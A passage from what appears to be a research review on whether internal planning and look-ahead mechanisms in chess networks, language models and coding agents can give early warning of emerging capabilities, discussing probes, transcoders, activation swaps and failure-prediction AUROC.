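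A puzzle counts as forgotten if the right first move is Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Leela also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones were on the board. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones chosen in a similar way, so forgetting is fairly common in positions of this kind.

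In one forgotten puzzle, the winning move sacrifices a rook. The network gave this move 88% probability at layer 10 and 61% at the second-to-last layer, but only 12% in the output, which favoured a safer rook move. Another part of the network, which estimates the chances of winning, gave 98% after the sacrifice and rated the position after the safer move as probably lost.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated all three look-ahead analyses on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the follow-up move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the same number in L12H12 again cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe's accuracy reached 79%, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They conclude that look-ahead works normally in these positions and that something else overrides it.

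That conclusion needs some care, because an early layer can favour the right move for crude reasons. In another forgotten puzzle, the winning queen capture had 63% probability after the first layer, long before the heads involved in look-ahead. Its final probability was 35.99%, just behind a pawn move at 36.12%.

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether look-ahead decides the move. They counted look-ahead as present if disrupting the follow-up square did more damage than 95% of the same disruptions at random squares, which was true of 85.9% of the puzzles they could test. Among the 2,068 of these puzzles where the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer, cutting the link in L12H12 removed it from first place in 29.9% of cases. Cutting a similar link in another head as well raised this to 44.4%, while control cuts did so in less than 10% of cases. These figures are lower bounds,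 since the information may also travel by other routes. This is good evidence that look-ahead produced the solution in a large minority of these puzzles, and it may have done so in many more.

### A preference for safe moves

The mistakes follow a pattern. The right line gives up material in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safety, and measured each layer's preferences with

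Δ = Σ π(m) × (c after m − c now)

π(m) is the layer's probability for move m, and c is a score for a feature such as king safety, taken from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 20, Δ is 7 − 6 = 1. Over the late layers, the preferences shifted from making threats towards protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

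To test whether this shift causes the mistakes, the researchers pushed the activations at the second-to-last layer in a direction that made the opponent's threats affect the final output less. They chose the strength of the push on a general set of 10,000 puzzles. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set. Within the general set, it gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

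One objection is that any push towards aggressive moves should help, because the right first move is a capture, check or sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles. The same push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no visible solution to recover. Sandmann and colleagues reply that three of their four safety-related directions worked better than their association with such moves would predict, and that random directions did far less. The preference for safety is probably a major cause of the forgetting, but the 71.7% is not a reliable estimate of the share of puzzles that look-ahead had already solved.

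Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, used a different method and found a similar case in a newer Leela network. The network gave a mate in one a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Switching off a single feature that detects one of its own pawns raised the mate's probability to 90.6%. They traced the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence, though this detailed analysis covers only one position.

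### A gap that may never close

In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead did not decide Leela's move even after training had finished, which shows that the gap between having a mechanism and acting on it can last. If an alarm triggered by look-ahead were meant to predict that Leela would start choosing the right move in such a position, it would be a false alarm.

The training objective does not seem to be the cause. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the kind of search that had generated Leela's training data, and on average 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move. Training would have pushed Leela towards the solution if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. More training on ordinary games might not help, since caution is usually sensible in those games.

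Whether the gap closes also depends on what surrounds the network. Sandmann and colleagues put the search back and counted how often the engine played the right first move. They also tried a version that took its move suggestions from the second-to-last layer:

| Puzzles | Source of suggestions | 1 node | 8 nodes | 32 nodes | 800 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 97.8% |
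| Forgotten | Second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 98.6% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Second-to-last layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.97% |

A node is roughly one position that the search examines. With a single node, the engine plays the network's top move, and the 0% and 100% in that case follow from how the puzzles were chosen. A developer who tested the network alone would see it fail every forgotten puzzle, but a search of only eight nodes solves more than half of them. The search can find the answer by trying the move and evaluating the result, so its success does not show that it uses the network's internal look-ahead. But it finds the answer sooner with move suggestions from before the final layer, so the solution inside the network is useful even when the network's output does not reflect it.

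### The missing training history

These experiments all examine finished networks, so they do not show whether look-ahead formed before Leela could solve the puzzles. A literature search found no study that tracked look-ahead across the checkpoints of a Leela training run. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks of different sizes and training generations, but ran their causal tests on only one of them.

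The most closely related study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), examines the DeepMind program that inspired Leela. It measures how well probes can read human chess concepts at every layer throughout training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites one example from that study, the advantage of having both bishops, which was clearest very late in training. These measurements show when a concept becomes readable, but a network can represent the value of two bishops without looking ahead.

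A similar study of look-ahead seems feasible. Lichess puzzles come with their solutions, so the same labels would work throughout training, unlike the labels for the Sokoban probes. Sandmann and colleagues have shown that the tests can detect look-ahead even when the network chooses the wrong move, as an early checkpoint usually would. The causal tests would be harder to interpret at the earliest checkpoints, because the network may already give the right move so little probability that a further drop would mean little. Researchers would also need negative runs, in which a chess network never learns to look ahead.

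## Qwen-3: planning features in models that still fail the task

The chess networks had all finished training, so researchers could not tell whether look-ahead had formed before the ability to solve puzzles. Comparing finished models of different sizes partly solves this problem. If a small model contains pieces of a mechanism that only a larger model uses reliably, finding those pieces could warn developers of what the larger model can do. Hanna and Ameisen made this comparison with Alibaba's Qwen-3 language models and found planning features in mid-sized models that often fail a simple planning task.

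### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

In this task, the model continues sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where it has to write "an" before "accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends only on the noun, so a model that reliably picks the right article must already have information about a word it has not written.

Hanna and Ameisen call their two conditions for latent planning forward and backward planning. The representation of a future word has to make the model write that word (forward) and choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward). Continuing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may involve forward planning, since the model may represent Austin by the time it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it does not plan backward. (The term has other uses. Xu (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, applies it to finding paths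 through a graph in a single pass, where GPT-5.4 managed seven steps.)

A successful probe satisfies neither condition, since a model's output can be predictable without any planning. Some researchers have nonetheless taken successful probes as evidence of planning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear probes on activations at the end of a prompt to predict six properties of the coming answer, including its length, the number of reasoning steps and which of four animals would appear in a story. The probes did better than chance on all six, and they predicted an answer's length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Within each model family, the probes worked better on larger models, but this pattern did not hold between families. Dong and colleagues call this planning but leave open whether the representations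 influence the answer.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added a causal test. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. On Llama-3 8B, a model from the original study, their probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at almost every layer, close to the original result. They then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. For every model, the new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change.

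The swap covered only one token, and the model could still read the rest of the story, so it may have recovered the original animal from elsewhere. Even so, the activations that the probe read did not usually determine the animal. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the words before the animal seldom prepare for it. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", but many animals are small and curious. The simplest explanation is that some openings make certain animals more likely, and a probe can learn this whether or not the model has already selected one.

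### Finding the planned word

To look for planning directly, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. Every layer of a transformer contains a block of neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates this block using many more units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

h′ ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here h is the block's input, h′ is its output, z is the list of features, and f sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely.

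They then draw a feature circuit, a diagram of how the active features affect one another and the output. The calculation holds fixed how much each attention head attends to each token, so the diagram leaves out any effect that works by changing this. In the 14B model, a typical circuit runs from "financial records" to features for "accountant", then to features that promote "an", and finally to the output "an".

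The "accountant" features are the planning features. To find such features automatically, Hanna and Ameisen looked for ones that were active at the word "is" and either promoted the expected noun or had that noun in at least five of their ten most activating texts. The test set had 458 descriptions, 105 of which called for "an". A second task used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1" rather than "are 1".

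| Model | Recall of "an" | Planning features when "an" is right | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | 0 (always "a") | Very few | Near 0 |
| 4B | Intermediate | Many on successes, far fewer on failures | Just below chance |
| 8B | Higher than 4B | Many on successes, far fewer on failures | Perfect |
| 14B | Above 0.8 | Many on both | Perfect |

Recall of "an" is how often the model writes "an" when "an" is correct. All the models did well on "a", but "a" is the more common article.

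The smaller models can work out the number that follows the verb, but they do not use it to choose the verb. When supplied with the right verb, every model gave the right number of animals. When supplied with the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the right number and so wrote things like "there are 1 dog", while the 14B model often changed the number to fit the verb.

### Removing and boosting the features

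Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the planning features affect the choice of article. When a model had correctly chosen "an", they set these features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. When it had failed, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. This worked in the 4B and 8B models as well as the 14B one, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because a model can write "a" by default.

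An "accountant" feature might promote "an" directly. To test this, the researchers boosted the planning features while holding all other features constant. The effect was much weaker, and the boost lowered the probability of the right article about as often as it raised it. The planning features therefore work largely through the features that promote "an".

Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, so that writing "an" just starts the word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog". Also, when they boosted the noun features in unrelated stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which is hard to reconcile with the single-word explanation.

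The mechanism also extends beyond English. Chinese nouns take measure words, a little like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the right one depends on the noun that follows. Across ten sentences, replacing one noun's planning features with another's produced the expected measure word 20% of the time in the smallest model and 52% in the largest.

### How much warning the features give

Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to a warning across model sizes. Suppose a developer wants to know in advance when recall of "an" will exceed 0.8, which first happens at 14B, and uses as a warning sign the presence of planning features that raise the probability of "an" when boosted. Those features appear at 4B. If the developer trained the models in order of size, the warning would come from a model, and the rise in recall from one 3.5 times as large. On the verb task, the second model would be twice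 as large as the first.

However, ordinary testing would have given the same warning. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never wrote "an" and seldom had any planning features active. At 4B, both the features and correct answers were present, and recall kept rising with size, so anyone who plotted recall against size would have expected the improvement. To give earlier warning than that plot, the planning features would have to appear in a model that never gets these items right, and none of the five models fits that description.

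The 4B and 8B models also have far fewer planning features active when they fail an item than when they succeed, so counting active features comes closer to measuring current ability than to predicting future ability. The boosting experiment is more encouraging because it worked on items the models had failed. At least some of the features and their connections to "an" were therefore already in place, but the features were not active enough.

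Hanna and Ameisen could study finished models of every size, so they had the benefit of hindsight. But they needed less hindsight than the researchers who analysed grokking, because their search rule requires only the expected noun. A developer could apply this rule to a 4B model before training a 14B one, if she had a transcoder for the 4B model and thought of the task in advance.

Five models from one family are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The closest to a negative case is a Spanish version of the task, in which each model had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. Recall of "la" improved with model size but never passed 0.6. The models had few planning features, and changing them had little effect. It is reassuring that the weak signal matched the weak ability, but one task cannot show how often a strong signal would be a false alarm.

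Training matters as well as size. The results above all come from instruction-trained models. From 1.7B upwards, the base models did better on "an", but on the verb task only the instruction-trained models reached high recall of "is". A developer who worked out how much warning internal features usually give under one training recipe could not assume the same amount under another.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

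Choosing "an" requires planning only one word ahead. Rhyming couplets allow a longer plan, because the writer can choose the last word of a line before starting it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

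Features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features promoted the final word and also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" earlier in the line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The candidates influenced both the ending and the words before it, as latent planning requires.

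The researchers also injected a planned word, either "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. For instance, a line about a stack of books became "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". The final word changed only when the researchers steered the features at the line break.

This is strong evidence that the model can plan a line, but weaker evidence about how often it does. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the rest, or the transcoder may have missed the features. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present the successes. A newer method, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, translates activations into ordinary English.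 Its translations indicate that Claude Opus 4.6 also plans to end a couplet with "rabbit". Neither result includes smaller or earlier models that could show when the planning began.

### Rhyming with little preparation

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines written by the 32B model. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme, or about 80% if a matching vowel was enough. But its circuits seldom resembled Haiku's, and it usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads retrieved the rhyming sound from there, and the model then produced a word that fit.

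To test for planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, turning down the features for the original rhyme and turning up those for a different one. The largest models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which satisfies the first condition. The second condition requires the rest of the second line to have changed in a way that prepares for the new rhyme. To check this, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered versions of that line, and had the model finish both while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often with either version, so the changes to the earlier words had not made the model more likely to produce it.

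A few circuits did contain something more like a short plan. For instance, a feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers boosted such features while the models continued unrelated stories, and measured the share of outputs that were coherent, contained the feature's word and led up to it with a suitable phrase. This share grew with model size but was only about 10% for the 14B model.

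Hanna and Ameisen offer a possible reason for the lack of planning. During ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each word of an existing text and is then given the correct word, whatever it predicted. If it wrongly predicts "a", it is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake slightly increases its loss on the first word but not on the second. In reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, a poor early choice can spoil everything that follows, which should favour planning more strongly. If they are right, planning could appear earlier in models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning than a trend across models trained mainly on existing text would suggest.

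### A disagreement about when planning begins

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, came to a more positive conclusion after testing 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they measured the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one sound and those ending in the other. They then multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. In all but the models that were worst at rhyming, the second line ended in the new sound about as often as the unaltered model rhymed correctly.

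To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues delete part of a couplet and have the model fill in the rhyme again. For example, a model might follow a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", and the model fills in the missing word. If it had chosen the earlier words to lead up to an "-ick" rhyme, it should often produce one again without seeing "brick". All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and larger models did so more often. The researchers conclude that planning is present from 1 billion parameters.

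The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. In Maar and colleagues' test, a line passes if it points towards its rhyme more often than chance, so a faint tendency is enough. Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder because an altered line must suit the new rhyme better than the original line does. They could also alter only the rhyme features their search rule found, and they say the rule misses many.

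The same difference affects the choice between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues used questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", and pushed each model from one noun towards the other. This changed how often the model wrote each article in all 23 models. Their prompts gave one example of each article, and they kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer. They also looked for a change in frequency, whereas recall above 0.8 requires the model to be right most of the time. If the event is any detectable influence of the noun on the article, it has happened by 1 billion parameters, and an alarm at 4 billion is too late. The lead time therefore depends heavily on how forecasters define the event.

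Another problem with this test of the article is that one noun in every pair takes "a" and the other takes "an", so the added difference might carry the article itself as well as the noun. A small experiment with "is" and "are" in Gemma-3-27B suggests that this can happen. Pushing in one direction changed the verb in 53% of cases but never changed the number that followed. In the other direction, the verb and the number each changed in about 9% of cases. One prompt did give good evidence of planning, because the push made the model answer "1" in 58% of cases, while the model never answered "1" when the researchers wrote "is" for it.

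Maar and colleagues also tried to steer two models towards a particular rhyming word instead of a sound, using "night" and "light". They could shift the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. Smaller models may settle on a sound in advance and choose the word later, while Haiku's features stood for particular words. Maar and colleagues suspect that planning for a specific word develops as models get larger, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

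### Planning sites as a warning

In the couplet experiments described earlier, Ma and Rui distinguish planning-compatible representations from causally active planning sites. A representation is planning-compatible if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it unusually well. A planning site is causally active if swapping in activations from a different rhyme redirects the output. They test only the final rhyme, so even an active site does not show backward planning. The table shows how often the model switched to the new rhyme when they swapped the activations of all layers at once. The probe signal counts as clear if the probe did reliably better at the line break than at the first token of the second line.

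| Model | Probe signal at line break | Switched after swap at rhyme word | Switched after swap at line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | Clear | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | Clear | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | Clear | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | Clear | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen-3 8B | Not clear | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | Clear | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | Not clear | 79% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | Clear | 75% | 2% |

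A developer could not tell from the probe whether larger models in a family will use the line break. In Gemma-3, the probe signal was there at 1 billion parameters and the model began to use the line break only at 27 billion, which looks like an excellent early warning. But the probe would have given the same warning for Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3 70B, neither of which uses the line break, though larger models in those families might. Model size is not a reliable guide to when a model will start using the line break either. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme strongly from the line break in Gemma-2-9B, which is smaller than the Gemma-3 12B in which Ma and Rui found no effect.

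A more specific precursor might give better warning. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the end of the first line to the line break. Swapping all five redirected the rhyme in 46% of cases, but swapping any one of them, or only the three that attended most strongly to the rhyme word, had no measurable effect. A developer who tested heads one at a time would have missed the mechanism. Ma and Rui did not report whether the same heads had begun to form in the smaller Gemma-3 models, so it is unknown whether they would have given early warning.

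It is also unclear what such a warning would be about, since Llama-3 70B can rhyme without an active site at the line break. Maar and colleagues leave open whether the extra route through the line break helps the Gemma models plan better. Until someone shows that it does, the appearance of this route shows only that a model has changed how it rhymes, and the model may not be able to plan any further ahead.

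## Reasoning models and agents: how many steps ahead hidden states reach

A model has to look one word ahead to choose "an" before "accountant", and one line ahead to prepare a rhyme. A coding agent may work through 50 or more steps, each with reasoning, a tool call and a result. Several groups have measured how far ahead a model's hidden states (its activations) carry information in multi-step tasks. Their results are hard to compare because a "step" can be a token, a move on a grid or a tool call. None of these units matches the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people.

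### Two tokens ahead

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, probed Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model while they reasoned in writing. The researchers had trained the smaller model on the test tasks with reinforcement learning so that it would reason more directly and show planning at its best. Each probe was a small trained network that took the hidden state at one token and predicted either the next eight tokens, the final answer or the total length of the reasoning.

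In the specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. The paper calls these tokens "steps", but the two together amount to a word or two. Accuracy declined after that, except on tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern, and the longer reach there may only reflect how predictable the text is.

The clearest result comes from Parity, a task in which the model must determine whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The model goes through the sequence in writing and keeps count. The probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, about chance, after the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last. For Qwen3-32B, the probability rose from 0.51 to 0.94 at the same point.

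Xu and colleagues conclude that language models have a "myopic" planning horizon. This is convincing for results but less so for the procedures that produce them. The Parity probe shows that the model does not work out the answer ahead of its written count, but the model could still have a plan for counting. A cashier adding up a bill, for example, knows what she will do at every step but does not know the total until the end.

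On questions about facts and common sense, the probe could often pick out the final answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But on almost every task, this early reading was less accurate than the model's answer when it had to respond without reasoning. The early signal therefore looks more like a rough first guess than the product of hidden reasoning. The length probe has a similar weakness. It worked well on Parity, where a longer input needs a longer count, but not on a task where reasoning length depends on the route between two points in a graph.

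### One move or five

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it move to a goal one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls. The researchers trained small transformers as probes to read the next ten moves from the activations of three tokens, either just before the model began to reason or just after it finished. Each probe output all ten moves at once, so it could not use its prediction of one move to predict the next.

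Their best probe predicted the next move 66% of the time after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% for the same type of probe beforehand. Accuracy for the next five moves was only 7% before the reasoning and lower afterwards.

A five-move prediction counts as correct only if all five moves are right. If the probe had a 41.5% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others, it would get all five right about 1.2% of the time (0.415⁵). The actual figure is 7.3%, about six times as high. Random guessing among four directions would succeed about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵).

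Random guessing is a weak baseline, however. An agent crossing an open grid often repeats the same move, so a probe that read only the first direction and repeated it five times would also do much better than 0.1%. Comparing the probe with that rule would show how much of the 7.3% reflects a route rather than a repeated first move. Arghal and colleagues offer evidence that the probe was not solving the maze on its own, since a four-layer version did not consistently beat the two-layer one.

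Reasoning seems to narrow what the probe can recover from the activations. After reasoning, predictions of up to four moves improved, but longer ones got worse. Another probe, which reconstructed the map from the activations, identified about 75% of squares correctly before reasoning and 60% after. Once the model has worked through the problem in writing, it has to output only one move. The activations at the last few tokens may encode just that move, even if the earlier text describes the whole route.

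Poor perception might also look like poor planning in a behavioural test. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, so the agent may have chosen a sensible route through a grid it represented inaccurately. But the decoded maps are rough, and overall the agent's moves fitted the real grid better than they fitted the maps.

It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes decode. The researchers swapped in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they swapped all layers at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Swapping a single layer at the tokens they had probed had no effect.

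### Plans kept in the text

If an agent writes its plan down, its activations may be the wrong place to look for it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, studied this with Llama-3.1-70B in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. Early in each task they asked the model for a step-by-step plan, which stayed in its context from then on. They later replayed the same actions and observations without the request and the plan, and compared the hidden states just before each action:

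contrast = 1 − cos(h with plan, h without plan)

The cosine is 1 when the two hidden states point in the same direction, so a contrast of 0 means removing the exchange did not change the hidden state's direction. Over 80 tasks, the average contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

The model may not have forgotten its plan. By the second action, both versions of the history included the first action and the thought behind it, which the model had written with the plan in view. The version without the plan therefore still contained some of it. The histories also differed in length, which can change hidden states whatever the missing text contained. The pattern did not hold in a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, where the contrast grew over the run to about 0.13.

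A transformer can attend to its whole context at every step, so it has little need to carry the plan forward in the activations of the latest token. It can look up the next item when needed, much as Qwen-3 14B retrieved a rhyme from the end of the previous line. A probe on the latest token might find almost no trace of a detailed plan, even if the agent was following it exactly.

Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when the surrounding software deletes old messages to save space. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history, 22.0% when it kept only the instructions and the last four messages, and 20.7% when it also kept its written plan. The surviving records do not allow a proper estimate of uncertainty, but there is no sign that the plan made up for the missing history. The agent apparently relied on the record of what it had seen and done.

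Written reasoning can also store useful work. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) cut off a small model's reasoning partway through maths problems and compared letting it continue with making it start again, for the same total tokens. Continuing was better in all nine cases where the totals matched exactly.

If two models have identical notes, the better agent will be the one that finds the relevant line and acts on it. Researchers seeking early warning should therefore look for precursors of that skill, which might be a set of attention heads that retrieve earlier commitments rather than a plan stored at one token. None of the experiments here tested for such heads.

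In 31 runs where another model judged that the agent had strayed from its plan, the contrast fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the first deviation. This resembles a warning within a run, but the analysis covered only runs that went wrong. Since the contrast falls quickly in general, an alarm based on it could easily go off in runs that stay on course, and Mehta and Datta say it is not a usable early warning.

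### When probes and mutual information disagree

How researchers measure a probe's success can also make its result unclear. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through graphs to learn how much a model's processing of the prompt was related to each token it would write later.

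They first trained networks to compress the hidden states. All the states from the prompt, often hundreds of thousands of numbers, became one of 256 codes. The final hidden state behind each later token became one of 64 codes. They then calculated the mutual information between the two:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes, and p is how often each code or pair occurs. The mutual information is 1 bit if A and B each take two equally common values and always match, and 0 if they are independent.

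On the grammar task, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. On path-finding, it did not decline steadily. In the shorter version, where the path has two intermediate points, the prompt states shared more information with the second point than with the first. The second point is next to the goal, so the model may have been working backwards. How far ahead the models computed seems to have depended on what the task required.

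Ordinary probes gave much less clear results. On the grammar task, a probe that predicted later tokens clearly beat guessing only for the next token, and a probe that predicted later hidden states had similar errors at every distance.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example. Let X be a random number between 0 and 10. Let Y₁ always be 0, and let Y₂ equal X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe given X predicts Y₁ perfectly, although X contains no information about it, but makes errors on Y₂, which does depend on X. Comparing the raw errors would therefore make X seem more informative about Y₁ than about Y₂.

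This is a good argument against comparing raw errors, but not against using probes. A researcher could compare each probe's error with that of the best guess made without seeing X. The improvement would be zero for Y₁ and positive for Y₂. The researchers ran their probes on the grammar task, where mutual information also indicated a short horizon, so the comparison does not show that probes would have missed the longer horizon in path-finding.

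Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each mutual information value by the largest one in the same experiment, and they warn against treating the result as an absolute score for planning. This scaling makes it difficult to compare different checkpoints or models, which a monitor has to do. High mutual information, like a successful probe, also doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

A ratio from the same study is more promising for comparing models. Each graph had two correct paths and at least one dead end. The researchers measured how much information the prompt states carried about the correct path the model did not take, then divided it by how much they carried about a dead end. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model had represented an alternative solution. Two training methods produced ratios of 7.60 and 6.29 on short paths, and 1.45 and 1.82 on long ones. On both tasks,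 the more accurate model had the higher ratio. However, the ratio came from problems the finished models had already solved, so it gives no evidence of lead time.

### Reading how hard the task is

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) report the longest horizon so far for a working agent. They recorded 22,714 runs in which two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, tried to fix real software. Their probes used the hidden state at one step to predict whether the code would pass its tests some number of steps later. For Laguna on two sets of tasks, the AUROC fell from about 0.77 and 0.82 for the current code to 0.55 and 0.65 for the code 25 steps later, then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60, out to 50 steps.

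Silva and colleagues interpret this as foresight about edits the agent has not yet made. There are two simpler explanations. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits, so the code may not change at all over the next 25 steps. The AUROC also stays level from 25 to 50 steps, which suggests that the probe is detecting something that does not change during the run, such as the task's difficulty. The researchers tested their probes on tasks outside the training data, which prevents memorisation, but a probe can still learn what hard tasks have in common.

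*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a predictor can score using task difficulty alone. An agent tried two tasks ten times each and solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each run and scores it by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed run and a successful one, the predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. With ties counting as half, its AUROC is 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task.

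The general formula is:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between tasks)

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. In the sets of runs studied, w was below 0.0007, so the pooled figure reflected almost nothing about individual runs.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested what hidden states add, using Silva and colleagues' runs on one set of 500 tasks, with ten attempts per task. They trained linear probes on four layers after one, three, five and ten turns to predict whether the whole run would fail. Among attempts at the same task, the average AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. Only one combination of layer and turn was reliably above chance, with an AUROC of 0.551 for Qwen.

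The probes could detect a signal, since they reached 1.000 when the researchers added a feature that gave away the outcome. They also identified which software project the agent was working on almost perfectly. The Laguna data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker effect.

Bulut found the same issue in mathematical reasoning. A probe on a 7-billion-parameter model predicted success from the model's first four tokens with a pooled AUROC of 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem the AUROC was 0.496, about chance. The table also includes results from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, who used the behaviour of SWE-agent, a coding system, to predict failure.

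| What the predictor uses | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Task failure rate only (SWE-agent) | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Behaviour in first 2 turns (SWE-agent) | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| Behaviour in first 20 turns (SWE-agent) | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Hidden states after 4 tokens (Bulut) | 0.849 | 0.496 |

Individual runs become more predictable as they go on, so probes later in a run might do better. Bulut also found a weak signal (AUROC 0.556) within problems from about the 32nd token when he trained a probe specifically to look for it.

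A signal about difficulty could still help forecast capabilities. A developer wants to know when a model will begin to succeed at a type of task, not whether one attempt will fail. Hidden states would give early warning if they showed a task becoming easier for the model before its success rate rose. But the probe would have to measure how hard the task is for this model at this point in its training. Qwen's and Laguna's success rates on the 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.863, so a probe could predict either model's results well by detecting features that make a task hard for both and that would not change as the model improved.

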